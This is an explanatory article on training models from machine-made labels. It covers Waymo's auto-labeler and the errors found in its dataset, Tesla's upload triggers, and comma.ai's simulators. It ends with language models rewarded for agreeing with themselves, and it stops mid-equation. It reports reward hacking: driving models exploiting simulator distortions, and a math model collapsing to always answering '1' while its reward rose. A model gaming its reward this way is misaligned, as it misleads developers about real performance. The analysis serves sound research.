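Qi and colleagues also compared the auto-labeler with people. They chose five recordings at random from the 202 in the validation set and had each relabeled three times, independently. Twelve experienced labelers shared the work, producing about 2,300 labels, one for each tracked object. For vehicles, the researchers then compared both the new human labels and the auto-labeler's labels with the original human labels.

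| Average precision | Overlap 0.7 | Overlap 0.8 | Overlap 0.7, seen from above | Overlap 0.8, seen from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.5 | 60.5 | 93.9 | 86.3 |
| Auto-labeler | 85.4 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 87.6 |

The machine's largest shortfall came from errors in height, which don't count when the boxes are compared from above. When height is included, drawing the box for a 1.5 m tall car 30 cm too short is enough to reduce the overlap to 0.8.

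People agreed with one another less than might be expected. When a new human box matched an original one, they overlapped by 81% on average, or 88% seen from above. The machine's figures were almost the same, at 80% and 87.5%. Beyond 50 m, the machine's average overlap was higher than people's, at 76% against 73%, but this may be partly because it missed some of the hardest vehicles. The average leaves out unmatched boxes, and the machine had only 5,338 matched boxes at that range, compared with 6,135 for people.

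The study is good evidence that the machine placed boxes around ordinary vehicles about as accurately as people did. But it covers only 100 seconds of driving, which is too little to show how the machine handles rare cases. In other recordings, Qi and colleagues found that it missed seated pedestrians and mostly hidden objects, and drew boxes around objects that only resembled cars. These errors are systematic, so a student model trained on the machine's labels could learn them.

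### Training a smaller model on the labels

The student in these experiments was a detector fast enough to run in a car. Qi and colleagues trained the auto-labeler on 79 human-labeled recordings and used it to label the other 719.

| Student's training data | Average precision for vehicles |
|---|---|
| 79 human-labeled recordings | 64.3 |
| The same 79, plus 719 auto-labeled | 70.0 |
| All 798 human-labeled | 71.2 |

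The auto-labels gave the student about 83% of the improvement that human labels for the same recordings would have given.

Another test evaluated the student on mostly rainy recordings from Kirkland, Washington. The student scored 59.4 without training data from there, 60.3 after training on its own pseudo-labels for the new recordings, and 64.2 after training on the auto-labeler's. The auto-labeler could correct some of the student's mistakes because it had more information. However, its labels were not a fully independent signal, because both models used the same lidar and an object that the lidar barely registered would affect both.

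Better refinement can make the labels more useful. In *LabelFormer*, Yang, Casas and colleagues (2023), from the company Waabi and the University of Toronto, describe a labeler that refines a whole track at once. They trained a detector on 150 human-labeled highway recordings, then added 500 auto-labeled ones. Average precision at a strict overlap threshold of 0.8 rose from 56.0 to 59.0. When they refined the labels for the 500 recordings with their own reconstruction of Waymo's method instead, average precision was 55.8, so more than four times as much data brought no gain at that threshold. These less accurate labels did help slightly at looser thresholds.

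Yang and colleagues point out that refinement only adjusts boxes that already exist. If the detector misses a cyclist, or the tracker swaps the identities of two cars, the error passes into the final labels.

### A public dataset with machine-made labels

Waymo used the 2021 labeler to build the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which researchers use to train and test models that predict where road users will go. The dataset holds 574 hours of driving from six US cities. A model typically receives one second of movement and predicts the next eight. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* that labeling this much data by hand would have cost too much. The labeler therefore produced the boxes and tracks of road users in the training, validation and test data.

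Software also labeled traffic lights from the car's camera images and used rules written by people to pick out pairs of road users that interact. Waymo's wider Open Dataset includes automatically labeled image regions. A companion set of written descriptions of the motion data is also auto-labeled, and Waymo says a version checked by people may follow.

To check the boxes, Ettinger and colleagues used the five recordings that people had relabeled. The auto-labeler's position errors were similar to those of people and much smaller than those of an onboard detector. The five recordings came from a different Waymo dataset and together are about 1/20,000 as long as the motion dataset. The check measured only where the boxes were, so it could not detect errors in the traffic light data or in how suddenly a car braked.

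#### Cars that seem to run red lights

*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 360,000 nine-second clips with traffic lights. The state of the light was missing or unknown in 71.7% of cases, mainly because the car's cameras capture only the lights that face it. In 15.7% of the clips, or roughly 57,000, at least one vehicle crossed the stop line on a red light. Real drivers do this far less often, so many of the lights must have been recorded as the wrong color.

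The researchers used traffic movement to correct the recorded light colors without human labels. A car crossing the stop line at speed suggests a green light, and a car standing at the line suggests a red one. Where this evidence was strong enough, their software overrode the recorded color. It then chose the closest combination of lights that signal-timing rules allow, so that conflicting directions would not be green together. After these corrections, only 2.9% of the clips contained a vehicle running a red light.

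That drop partly follows from the method, because software that chooses light colors to fit the traffic will find fewer violations. It could label a light green when a driver actually ran a red. Yan and colleagues also tested the method in a simulator, where they knew the true colors, and it was right 96% to 98% of the time. But they had chosen its settings in the same simulator, and the color errors they added there were random. Real camera errors may recur in the same conditions, such as low sun, and be harder to correct.

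When Ettinger and colleagues gave their best prediction model the traffic lights as an extra input, its average error for vehicles fell from 1.36 m to 1.34 m. Missing and wrong lights in the data could be one reason the gain was so small.

#### Braking that looks too gentle

Using later frames to refine a track can also remove real movements. For example, if a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and software averages the car's position over a one-second window, the strongest braking in the data falls to 3 m/s². The averaged position is within about 22 cm of the true one, and a box shifted that far still overlaps the true box by more than 90%. A test of box overlap would pass the label even though the label shows the driver braking half as hard. Waymo's labeler does not use this simple average, but it does combine frames from before and after each moment.

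Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, looked for such effects with evidence from outside the dataset. In January 2023 they filmed driverless taxis and the surrounding traffic in the Phoenix area from a helicopter. They compared three kinds of behavior:

- **Setting off at a green light.** Seven driverless cars that started behind a human driver followed about 2 seconds later. All 169 such gaps in the dataset were longer.
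- **Braking to a stop behind another car.** The researchers fitted a statistical model to 775 stops in the dataset. Under that model, 5 of the 38 stops filmed in Phoenix were very unlikely.
- **Changing lanes.** The 13 lane changes in Phoenix differed from the 200 in the dataset more than those 200 differed from one another.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains too few short gaps and too little hard braking. They suspect smoothing but acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from other causes. The dataset's drives took place in several cities before 2021, and Waymo had updated its driving software by 2023. Their significance test for braking also overstates certainty, because it treats 29,450 comparisons as separate evidence when they all involve the same 38 stops.

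Waymo's software updates cannot explain differences between human drivers in the dataset and human drivers elsewhere. In the dataset, the second car in a line set off an average of 2.89 seconds after the first, compared with 2.31 seconds in Lin and Thomas's 2005 traffic-camera study of three US intersections. The dataset's gaps were longer at every position in the line that the researchers compared. But they found no significant difference between human drivers in the dataset and the 110 cases in their own video. The evidence that the labels distort behavior is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence about traffic lights.

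*Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) reports another anomaly in data from the same source. Implausible reversals in jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) appeared at rates of 96% to 98% before smoothing. These figures concern the recording car's own path, so they are weak evidence about the labels for other road users.

### When one labeler makes both the training and the test data

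Researchers normally keep test data apart from training data so that a model cannot succeed by memorizing answers. This does not protect against errors in the labeler if it labeled both. Let y be a car's true future position, e the labeler's systematic error in that kind of scene, and f a model's prediction. The test measures

|f − (y + e)|.

If the labeler records y + e instead of the true value y, a model that predicts the truth, f = y, gets an error of |e|, while a model that has learned the labeler's mistake, f = y + e, gets an error of zero. Correcting the mistake therefore worsens a model's score. A larger test set would not help, since the same labeler would add the same error to the new examples.

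Objects missing from the labels have a similar effect. If the labeler never draws boxes around seated pedestrians, the test doesn't penalize a detector for missing them, and it counts each one the detector finds as a false alarm.

A prediction model may also receive clues that a car on the road would not have. The labeler refined the first second of each track in the motion dataset using what came later. The 2021 method gives one fixed box to a vehicle that stays parked throughout the recording, but a separate box in each frame to a vehicle that waits at a light and then drives off. These separate boxes probably vary slightly while the vehicle waits. If the dataset preserves this difference, a model could learn to tell from the first second which vehicles are about to move. That would raise its test score without improving its predictions in traffic.

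The two outside studies could find errors because they checked the labels against evidence prone to different errors. Zhang and colleagues used their own video. Yan and colleagues used only the dataset, but they compared traffic lights read from camera images with vehicle tracks made from lidar. A misread light does not change where the lidar places a car, so a contradiction between the two kinds of label could reveal the mistake.

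### What Waymo uses now

By the end of 2025, Waymo had built its system around one large foundation model trained on driving data, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The company adapts this model into three large teacher models. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator creates traffic scenes, and the Critic judges the driving. Each teacher then trains a smaller student model. Waymo still uses automatic labeling. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists "advanced auto-labelers" among the tools that prepare recorded drives for retraining. Neither post gives an error rate for the auto-labelers.

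Waymo's current system is a closed loop, unlike the open loop of the 2021 experiments. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings of driverless trips, and software generates better alternatives for the Driver to learn from. Waymo then tests the changes in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether they worked. The Critic's teacher also builds evaluation datasets automatically.

Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the Driver "grading its own homework". A separate model can catch many of the Driver's errors, especially if it is larger than the model in the car. But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, so they could share its weaknesses. If that model handled seated pedestrians badly, the Driver might pass too close to one, the Critic might not flag the error, and the Simulator might rarely generate such a scene.

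Waymo also has evidence that does not depend on the shared model or the Critic's output, including crash records and complaints from riders and residents. Over more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is strong evidence about overall safety, but serious crashes are too rare to reveal most individual labeling errors.

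Waymo says that people still help decide whether to release new software and that engineers examine the most complex cases. Because there are millions of miles to review each week, the Critic helps select those cases. A mistake it overlooks may reach an engineer only if a passenger complains, a crash occurs or someone checks a sample of the drives it passed.

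## Training cars on fleet driving: Tesla and comma.ai

Waymo labels the drives its own taxis record. Tesla and comma.ai, a small company that sells driver-assistance devices, can also learn from their customers' everyday driving. Software in Tesla's cars picks out moments worth uploading, and comma.ai uses the human driver's path as the label.

Learning from a person's driving is an old idea. Around 1990, a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University by copying the person at the wheel.

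### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

ALVINN took in camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and produced a steering direction. At first it trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, which took about six hours to generate, and it drove badly on curves sharper than the drawn ones. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a faster method. A person drove the van at about 4 mph while the network trained on the live images, with the person's steering as the label. After about five minutes, the network could follow the road by itself at up to 20 mph, including stretches it had not trained on.

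A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the training data never showed how to steer back from the edge. When the network drove, any small error could take the van to a position that its training hadn't covered.

To fill the gap, software shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, as if the van had been in a different place. It then computed a new steering label for each copy. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explains the rule: the correct steering brings the van back to the point that the person was steering toward, a fixed distance ahead. On a straight road, if that point is l meters ahead and the shift is d meters, the van must follow a circle of radius

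r = (l² + d²) / (2d).

For a point 20 m ahead, a shift of 25 cm requires a curve with a radius of about 800 m, and a shift of 1 m requires a radius of about 200 m. A formula therefore produced 14 more labels from each human label.

The method also allowed for occasional lapses by the driver. The network trained on a store of 200 scenes, and each new batch of 15 replaced the ten scenes with the lowest error and five chosen at random. Without the random replacements, a scene with a wrong steering label could have stayed in the store indefinitely, because its error would have remained high. Random replacement would not have corrected for a driver who always cut corners, because that driver would have kept supplying the same wrong label.

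Even with correct labels, the network could fail to learn to follow the road. ALVINN trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied heavily on the position of the ditch, which had predicted the driver's steering better than the faint edges of the road.

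Later teams kept the idea of adding off-center images. NVIDIA cites ALVINN for it in an account of PilotNet, the company's own steering network.

### How Tesla's cars choose what to upload

Tesla had more than a million cars collecting video by late 2021, according to Electrek (2021). Most of that video shows uneventful driving, so Tesla uses *triggers*, which are rules that flag moments worth uploading. Andrej Karpathy, then the head of AI at Tesla, explained the process at a computer vision conference in June 2021. Two reports of the talk, TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, describe a repeating cycle:

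1. Tesla installs a new network in customers' cars in *shadow mode*, in which the network runs on live video but controls nothing.
2. Software compares the network's output with an older network, the radar and the driver's behavior. Triggers flag disagreements, including those between cameras. They also flag situations that engineers have chosen in advance, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof.
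3. Large offline networks label the uploaded clips with the benefit of hindsight, as at Waymo, and with help from radar. People then clean up the labels.
4. Engineers turn wrong predictions into tests, add similar clips to the training data and retrain the network.

TechTalks reports more than 200 triggers, and Dynamically Typed reports 221. Both report seven rounds of the cycle, ending with one million 10-second videos and 6 billion labeled objects. Both took their figures from the same talk, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

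These figures are at least plausible. One million 10-second videos make about 2,800 hours, and 6 billion labels would be 600 for every second of video, so the total must count the same car many times as it moves from frame to frame. People could have made only a small share of these labels one at a time. At five seconds per label, 1,000 full-time workers would need about four years to make them all, whereas Tesla developed the triggers in four months. People may have checked an object's whole track at once, which is much faster, but Karpathy did not say how much human work the corrections took.

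Tesla still had a large labeling staff. CleanTechnica (2021) reported more than 1,000 in-house labelers that August, and Electrek put the number in the thousands in December.

People also had to think of the triggers. When someone in the audience asked whether software could generate them, Karpathy answered that a tunnel is "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit" as a challenge. A Tesla patent application describes a partly automatic alternative. According to the abstract, quoted by Electrek, a small classifier reads an intermediate result inside the car's network and gives the scene a score, which helps decide whether the car uploads the data. The application describes a design, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla's cars actually run. The classifier also can't detect an object if the network's intermediate result is the same with and without it.

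### What the triggers can miss

In a large fleet, these comparisons can reveal a recurring error even if they miss most instances of it. Suppose the network misses a certain type of trailer 100,000 times a month, and the driver or the older network contradicts it in only 1% of those cases. Tesla would still receive 1,000 clips a month.

Errors stay hidden when the network's output, the labels and the driver's behavior almost always agree. For example, if the old and new networks were both trained on labels that omitted trailers parked on the shoulder, neither detects such a trailer. The driver passes without braking because the trailer is not in the way, so no trigger fires. The error becomes dangerous when a trailer sticks out into the lane.

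Drivers' habits can have the same effect. If most people roll slowly through a particular stop sign, a network that predicts a slow roll will match them.

An upload does not guarantee a correction either. The offline labeler may miss the same trailer, and a person adjusting its boxes may not notice that one is missing.

Triggers for chosen situations, such as tunnels, are less vulnerable because they upload every matching clip, whether or not anything disagrees. A person reviewing those clips could find an error that nobody suspected, but only in situations that engineers have thought of. To find errors in other situations, Tesla could have people label a random sample of ordinary drives without showing them the machine's labels. Finding rare errors would require a large sample. If an error appears in one clip out of 10,000, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance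 of seeing it at least once.

Karpathy said that Tesla had started to ship cars without radar because the cameras had become so much better that the radar was "starting to contribute noise". Removing radar may have been right for driving, but it also removed an independent signal for checking the labels. To preserve that check, Tesla would need to keep radar or another distance sensor on some cars.

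Shadow mode also cannot show whether the network could recover from its own errors, because a person is driving and those errors never move the car. ALVINN's training had the same limit. *LEAD* (2025), a study of simulated driving, notes that a model that makes accurate predictions on recorded drives does not necessarily drive well once it is in control.

### Tesla's labeling since 2021

In June 2022, Tesla laid off about 200 Autopilot workers and closed an office in California (Ludlow and Hull, 2022, *Tesla lays off about 200 Autopilot workers and closes a California office*). The office had about 350 employees, whose work included labeling data from customers' cars. Many of those laid off were data annotation specialists, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla lays off hundreds of Autopilot workers in latest cuts* (2022).

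The layoffs are thin evidence that automatic labeling had replaced the workers, because Tesla was cutting staff across the company at the time. Even if all 200 had been labelers, they would have been less than a fifth of the labeling staff reported the previous August. Tesla has also advertised, in an undated job posting, for people to label images and video from its cars and from data collectors for Optimus, its humanoid robot.

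The training method seems to have changed as well. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated recruitment page, describes 48 networks trained on labels that software creates by combining a car's sensor data across space and time. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, describes the company's Full Self-Driving software as a single end-to-end network that uses only cameras, according to a profile published with Elluswamy's *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote* (2022). *End-to-end* means that one network turns video into driving, without separate hand-designed steps for finding lanes or cars. According to the same profile, Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin with no safety driver.

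An end-to-end network can learn directly from what drivers did, so it may need far fewer labeled objects. Elluswamy does not make clear how much of the training works this way, whether the 2021 triggers are still in use, how many labels people check or how often the labels are wrong. The 2021 talk is still the more detailed account of how Tesla found its errors, but Tesla may since have largely replaced the system it describes.

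### comma.ai and the driver's path

comma.ai's device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars while the driver supervises. In 2024, the company had more than 10,000 devices in use, and openpilot drove over half of their miles, according to its post *Autonomy*.

George Hotz, the founder of comma.ai, prefers labels that a sensor can measure. In *Imitation Learning*, written as geohot (2023), he points out that a simple sensor measures the steering angle, whereas "lane lines" have no clear definition for a labeler to apply. The driver's path is also recorded, so comma.ai trained a model to predict it from video.

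The model predicted the path well, but the car drifted out of the lane when the model steered. comma.ai gives the example of a car that is 10 cm off-center on a straight road. A human driver in that position would most likely continue straight, so the model predicts the same. The car therefore stays off-center, and further small errors add to the 10 cm.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Let yₜ be the car's distance from the center of the lane after t seconds. Each second, wind and steering errors push the car sideways by a random amount of typical size σ, and the model corrects a fraction k of the existing offset:

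yₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · yₜ + random push.

If the model corrects none of the offset (k = 0), the typical offset grows as σ√t and reaches about 49 cm after ten minutes with pushes of σ = 2 cm. If the model corrects 10% of the offset each second (k = 0.1), the typical offset levels off at σ / √(1 − (1 − k)²), or about 4.6 cm. A test on recorded drives would hardly distinguish the two models, because the human driver kept the car near the center, where both models would predict driving straight ahead.

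### The simulator that gave away the answer

comma.ai's solution resembled ALVINN's. Its engineers built a simulator from recorded drives, in which software altered each frame to look as if the car had moved sideways. They made the simulated car drift at random and trained the model to steer back to the path that the human had driven. In the simulator, this worked. In a real car, the model kept predicting that it was already on the right path, and it did not recover from drift.

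The cause was in the altered images. The early simulator warped each frame as though everything in view lay flat on the road, which visibly distorted cars, trees and buildings. Frames on the human's path needed no warping, and the distortion grew as the simulated car strayed further from it. The models, which comma.ai called "cheaters", could therefore work out the right correction from the distortion alone. Real camera images have no such distortion, so on the road the models always computed a correction of zero.

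This is a form of reward hacking, although the labels were correct by comma.ai's standard, which treated the human's path as ideal. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the fault, and a test set from the same simulator would not have revealed it, because its images would have contained the same clue. comma.ai discovered the fault by running the model in a real car.

ALVINN had shown a small version of the same fault. When its software shifted an image sideways, it had to fill a strip of ground the camera had not recorded. The original method smeared nearby pixels across the gap. The length of the smear closely tracked the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by it and then steered poorly on real images, which had no smear. A more realistic way of filling the gap reduced the steering error on 100 real test images by 37%.

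### Hiding the clue from the model

comma.ai considered a simulator without visible distortions too hard to build, so it tried to keep information about the distortion from reaching the part of the model that steers. It divided the model in two. A vision part turned each image into a list of numbers, and a steering part turned those numbers into a path.

The engineers trained the vision part on unaltered recordings, with a penalty on the amount of information it passed on. In simplified form, training minimized

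error in the predicted path + β · KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the probability distribution of the numbers for a given image, p is a reference distribution that stays the same for all images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from p, so every detail that the vision part passes on adds to the total. The position of the road is worth this cost because it improves the prediction. Details that would reveal warping are not, because the unaltered recordings contain no warping to detect. The engineers then froze the vision part and trained only the steering part in the simulator.

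The penalty was necessary. Before adding it, comma.ai tested the numbers from the vision part and found that it could still work out from them how the simulator had warped the image. This test is useful for any simulator of this kind because it can detect the clue directly, without a drive on the road.

The new model recovered from drift in a real car. comma.ai released it as an option in March 2021 and made steering without lane lines the default in July 2022, according to *Autonomy*.

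The company also improved the simulator, which now estimated the distance to each point in the scene and redrew the image from the new position. This did not remove the clue completely. According to a 2025 company post, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, some distortions still grew with the distance from the original position, and models exploited them. The simulator could not redraw reflections properly, which made night scenes especially difficult. Nothing else in the scene reacted to the simulated car either, so a neighboring driver never moved aside when it swerved. Comma.ai usually kept the simulated car within 4 m of its recorded position to limit the distortions.

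That short range also meant the simulator could show only small changes from the recorded speed, so the model had few examples of accelerating or slowing to a sensible speed. As a result, openpilot's models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. In the same notes, the company wrote that the risk of cheating had limited which improvements it could make to the driving model.

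### A learned simulator that also makes the labels

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a replacement that uses a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next, given recent frames and the car's movements. comma.ai's world model also predicts the path the car should take, and comma.ai uses that prediction as the training label for the driving model.

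The world model also learned from human driving, so on its own it would have the same drifting problem. The researchers solved this by giving it frames from later in the recorded drive. If the simulated car has moved half a meter to the left, the world model can use those frames to generate a path back to where the human driver ended up. Like Waymo's labeler, the world model uses later data that the driving model doesn't have.

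comma.ai made the change in two steps. In 2025, with *openpilot 0.10*, the world model began to supply the labels, while the images still came from the old simulator. In 2026, with *openpilot 0.11*, it supplied both. By then it had trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video and could simulate up to seven seconds at a time. The driving model's actions determine which scenes the world model generates and labels next, so this is a closed loop, but the driving model cannot change the world model itself.

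The company's claim that a driving model will not cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator seems too strong. A small model has less capacity to learn a simulator's peculiarities, but detecting a single clue can take very little capacity. ALVINN had only about five units between its input and output layers, and it learned to use the smear. A better reason for optimism is that generated images have less predictable flaws, as *Autonomy* suggests, so the flaws may reveal less about how far the car has moved. comma.ai could test this by checking again whether the simulated shift can be recovered from image details unrelated to the road.

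Using future frames could introduce a different clue. In some of the company's examples, the world model turns a traffic light green because later frames show the car driving on. If many of the driving model's training scenes are like this, too few might show the car waiting at a light that stays red. The company does not report this failure in real driving in its posts.

A labeler that has information from the future may also produce labels that the student cannot predict from its own inputs. For example, the world model might slow down for a cyclist who is still hidden behind a van. The driving model would receive the label "slow down" with nothing in the image to explain it, and might learn to slow down for vans in general. *LEAD* addresses this mismatch in simulated driving by limiting the labeling expert's extra information, among other changes. With these changes, the student drives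 better when it is in control.

The published evidence from the road is encouraging but limited. *openpilot 0.11* reports that after the learned simulator arrived, users of openpilot's test version began to choose its end-to-end speed control more often than the older, rule-based mode. This indicates that drivers prefer it, but doesn't measure how often it makes dangerous mistakes. comma.ai also tested the detection of stopped cars in 25 scenarios in CARLA, a separate simulator that people programmed by hand. Clues in comma.ai's own simulator would not help a model there, but 25 scenarios cover only a tiny part of driving.

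Drivers test the model more directly whenever they take over from openpilot. comma.ai hopes to eventually train on these takeovers, as LaND did with a sidewalk robot. A takeover can show where the model did something its driver didn't want, but drivers will rarely correct a habit they share with the people whose driving trained the model.

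## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Even when software computes a car's steering labels, it starts from a path that a person drove. A language model can train on math questions without any such outside signal. The model answers each question many times, software treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the solutions that reach that answer.

Training on math questions normally compares each answer with a known solution. Known solutions are expensive to produce and may not exist for problems beyond human ability. A vote among the model's own answers takes almost no extra computation, because this kind of training already samples many solutions per question.

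### How a vote becomes a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a simple version:

1. The model writes several solutions to each question in a batch.
2. Software extracts the final answers and counts them. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution y earns a reward: r(y) = 1 if its answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.
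4. Training makes solutions with an above-average reward for their question more likely. The updated model then votes on the next batch.

If 24 of 32 solutions give the answer 12, those 24 each get a reward of 1 and the other eight get 0. The average reward is 0.75, so training makes the 24 more likely and the eight less likely.

The reward formula doesn't use the true answer. A model that answers "1" to every question produces 32 matching answers each time, so every solution earns the maximum reward of 1, the same as if the model had solved every problem correctly. Answering "1" every time may also be much easier to learn than mathematics.

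### When the majority is right

Voting can still help at first, because a model's correct answers tend to agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sampled answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. With 31 samples, at least 16 must be right.

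| Chance that a single answer is right | Majority right, 3 samples | Majority right, 31 samples | Majority right, 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 87% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% | 2% |

As with the robot's labels for tall grass, more samples make the majority vote more likely to be correct if the model is usually right, and less likely if it is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers.

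Most math questions have more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win with less than half the votes. A correct answer with 30% wins if no wrong answer gets more than 10%, but it loses if 40% of the solutions make the same mistake. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions on which a wrong answer wins rises sharply with difficulty, so votes are least reliable where true answers are hardest to get.

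In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), raising the number of sampled solutions per question from 8 to 64 made each training step take five times as long but left the average score at 34.4%.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model with 7 billion parameters, on 16 questions per step with 32 solutions each. They tried three sets of questions and tested the model on three math competitions that were not in the training data.

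| Training questions | Number | Result of rewarding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Peak accuracy matched training on true answers, but fell after more than two passes through the data |
| AIME competition, 1983–2023 | 919 | Peak accuracy matched training on true answers |
| DAPO, the hardest set | 17,398 | Early gains matched training on true answers, then accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and collapsed |

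On all three sets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. On DAPO, that peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers, which kept improving slowly while the self-trained model got worse.

The reward jumped as accuracy on the competitions collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". This is reward hacking, and a team that watched only the reward would have thought training was going better than before.

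A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that harder questions cause collapse sooner because the model can make its answers agree more easily by ignoring the mathematics than by learning it.

### Three ways to avoid the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions with known answers, as a check set. Stopping training when accuracy on this set peaked gave close to the best accuracy on the other tests, because all of them peaked at nearly the same step. Early stopping needs few questions with known answers, but it only preserves the gains made so far.

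To **freeze the labels**, the researchers had the original model vote once on every question, stored the results and trained on those. The model being trained no longer affects its own labels. If it answers "1" to everything, it earns very little reward, because the stored answers differ from question to question. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes, and accuracy was comparable, but the stored labels still contain the original model's systematic errors.

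**Training on easier questions.** The researchers kept the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the model's accuracy or by how strongly its answers agreed with one another. Only the first method needs true answers. With either method, the model trained for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the whole set with true answers. The same easy questions worked for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, the reward quickly leveled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training could still lead to collapse.

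### Sharpening what the model already prefers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains both the gains and the collapse as *sharpening*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Training strengthens the model's existing preferences, whether they are right or wrong.

The formula given earlier for the drawer-opening robot arm, in which a smaller β allows larger changes, also applies here. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, it raises the probability of the majority answer from p to

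p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 80% in one step, then to 92% and 97% if the process repeats. The model becomes more accurate if that answer is correct. If it is wrong and the correct answer starts at 40%, the correct answer's probability falls to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more likely.

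Sharpening also occurs with confidence rewards, which need no vote. These rewards score a solution by how certain the model was of each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and found that they failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole solution.** This is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. At 90% per token, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores 0.00003. The model learned to write answers that were too short.
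- **Low average uncertainty, measured in two ways.** Repeating a predictable phrase lowers the average, so the model learned to repeat itself.
- **Self-certainty.** This measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible token as equally likely. Along with majority voting, it deteriorated most slowly.

The researchers varied the training settings, including the batch size and the number of solutions per question. Nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

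They also trained a small model on 25 math problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But training on one problem sometimes corrected the answer to another, so the overall effect cannot be predicted by looking at each problem separately.

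### Using collapse to choose a model

If collapse depends on how well a model's confidence matches the truth, the timing of collapse could help developers choose which model to train. The *model collapse step*, as He and colleagues define it, is the point at which the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards falls below 1%. Seven models reached it after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from later training on true answers.

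The test used about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for training each of them on true answers. This makes it a useful screening tool, although seven models from three families are a small sample.

He and colleagues state that the test needs no true answers. But they define reward accuracy as agreement with the reward the true answer would give, so a team would need some questions with known answers to tell when the collapse happened.

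### Why small sets of questions are safer

Some researchers apply majority voting at test time, training the model on the test questions before it gives its final answers. Shafayat and colleagues did this with the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and saw no collapse. The model soon gave nearly the same answer every time it was asked a given question. Once all 32 solutions to a question earn the same reward, none is above average, so training on that question no longer changes the model. In a large set, there are still questions that the model answers inconsistently, so training continues to push it toward a shortcut.

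He and colleagues tested the effect of training set size. They trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO questions. Training was stable with 32 and 128 questions, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. They repeated the sizes up to 512 with three random seeds. Every run with 32 questions was stable, and every run with 512 collapsed.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. Each question i has two possible answers, and zᵢ measures how strongly the model favors one over the other:

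zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ belongs to one question, v is a preference shared by all questions, such as a general tendency to answer "1", and λ is the strength of its influence. With N questions and a learning rate η, training changes zᵢ at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩,

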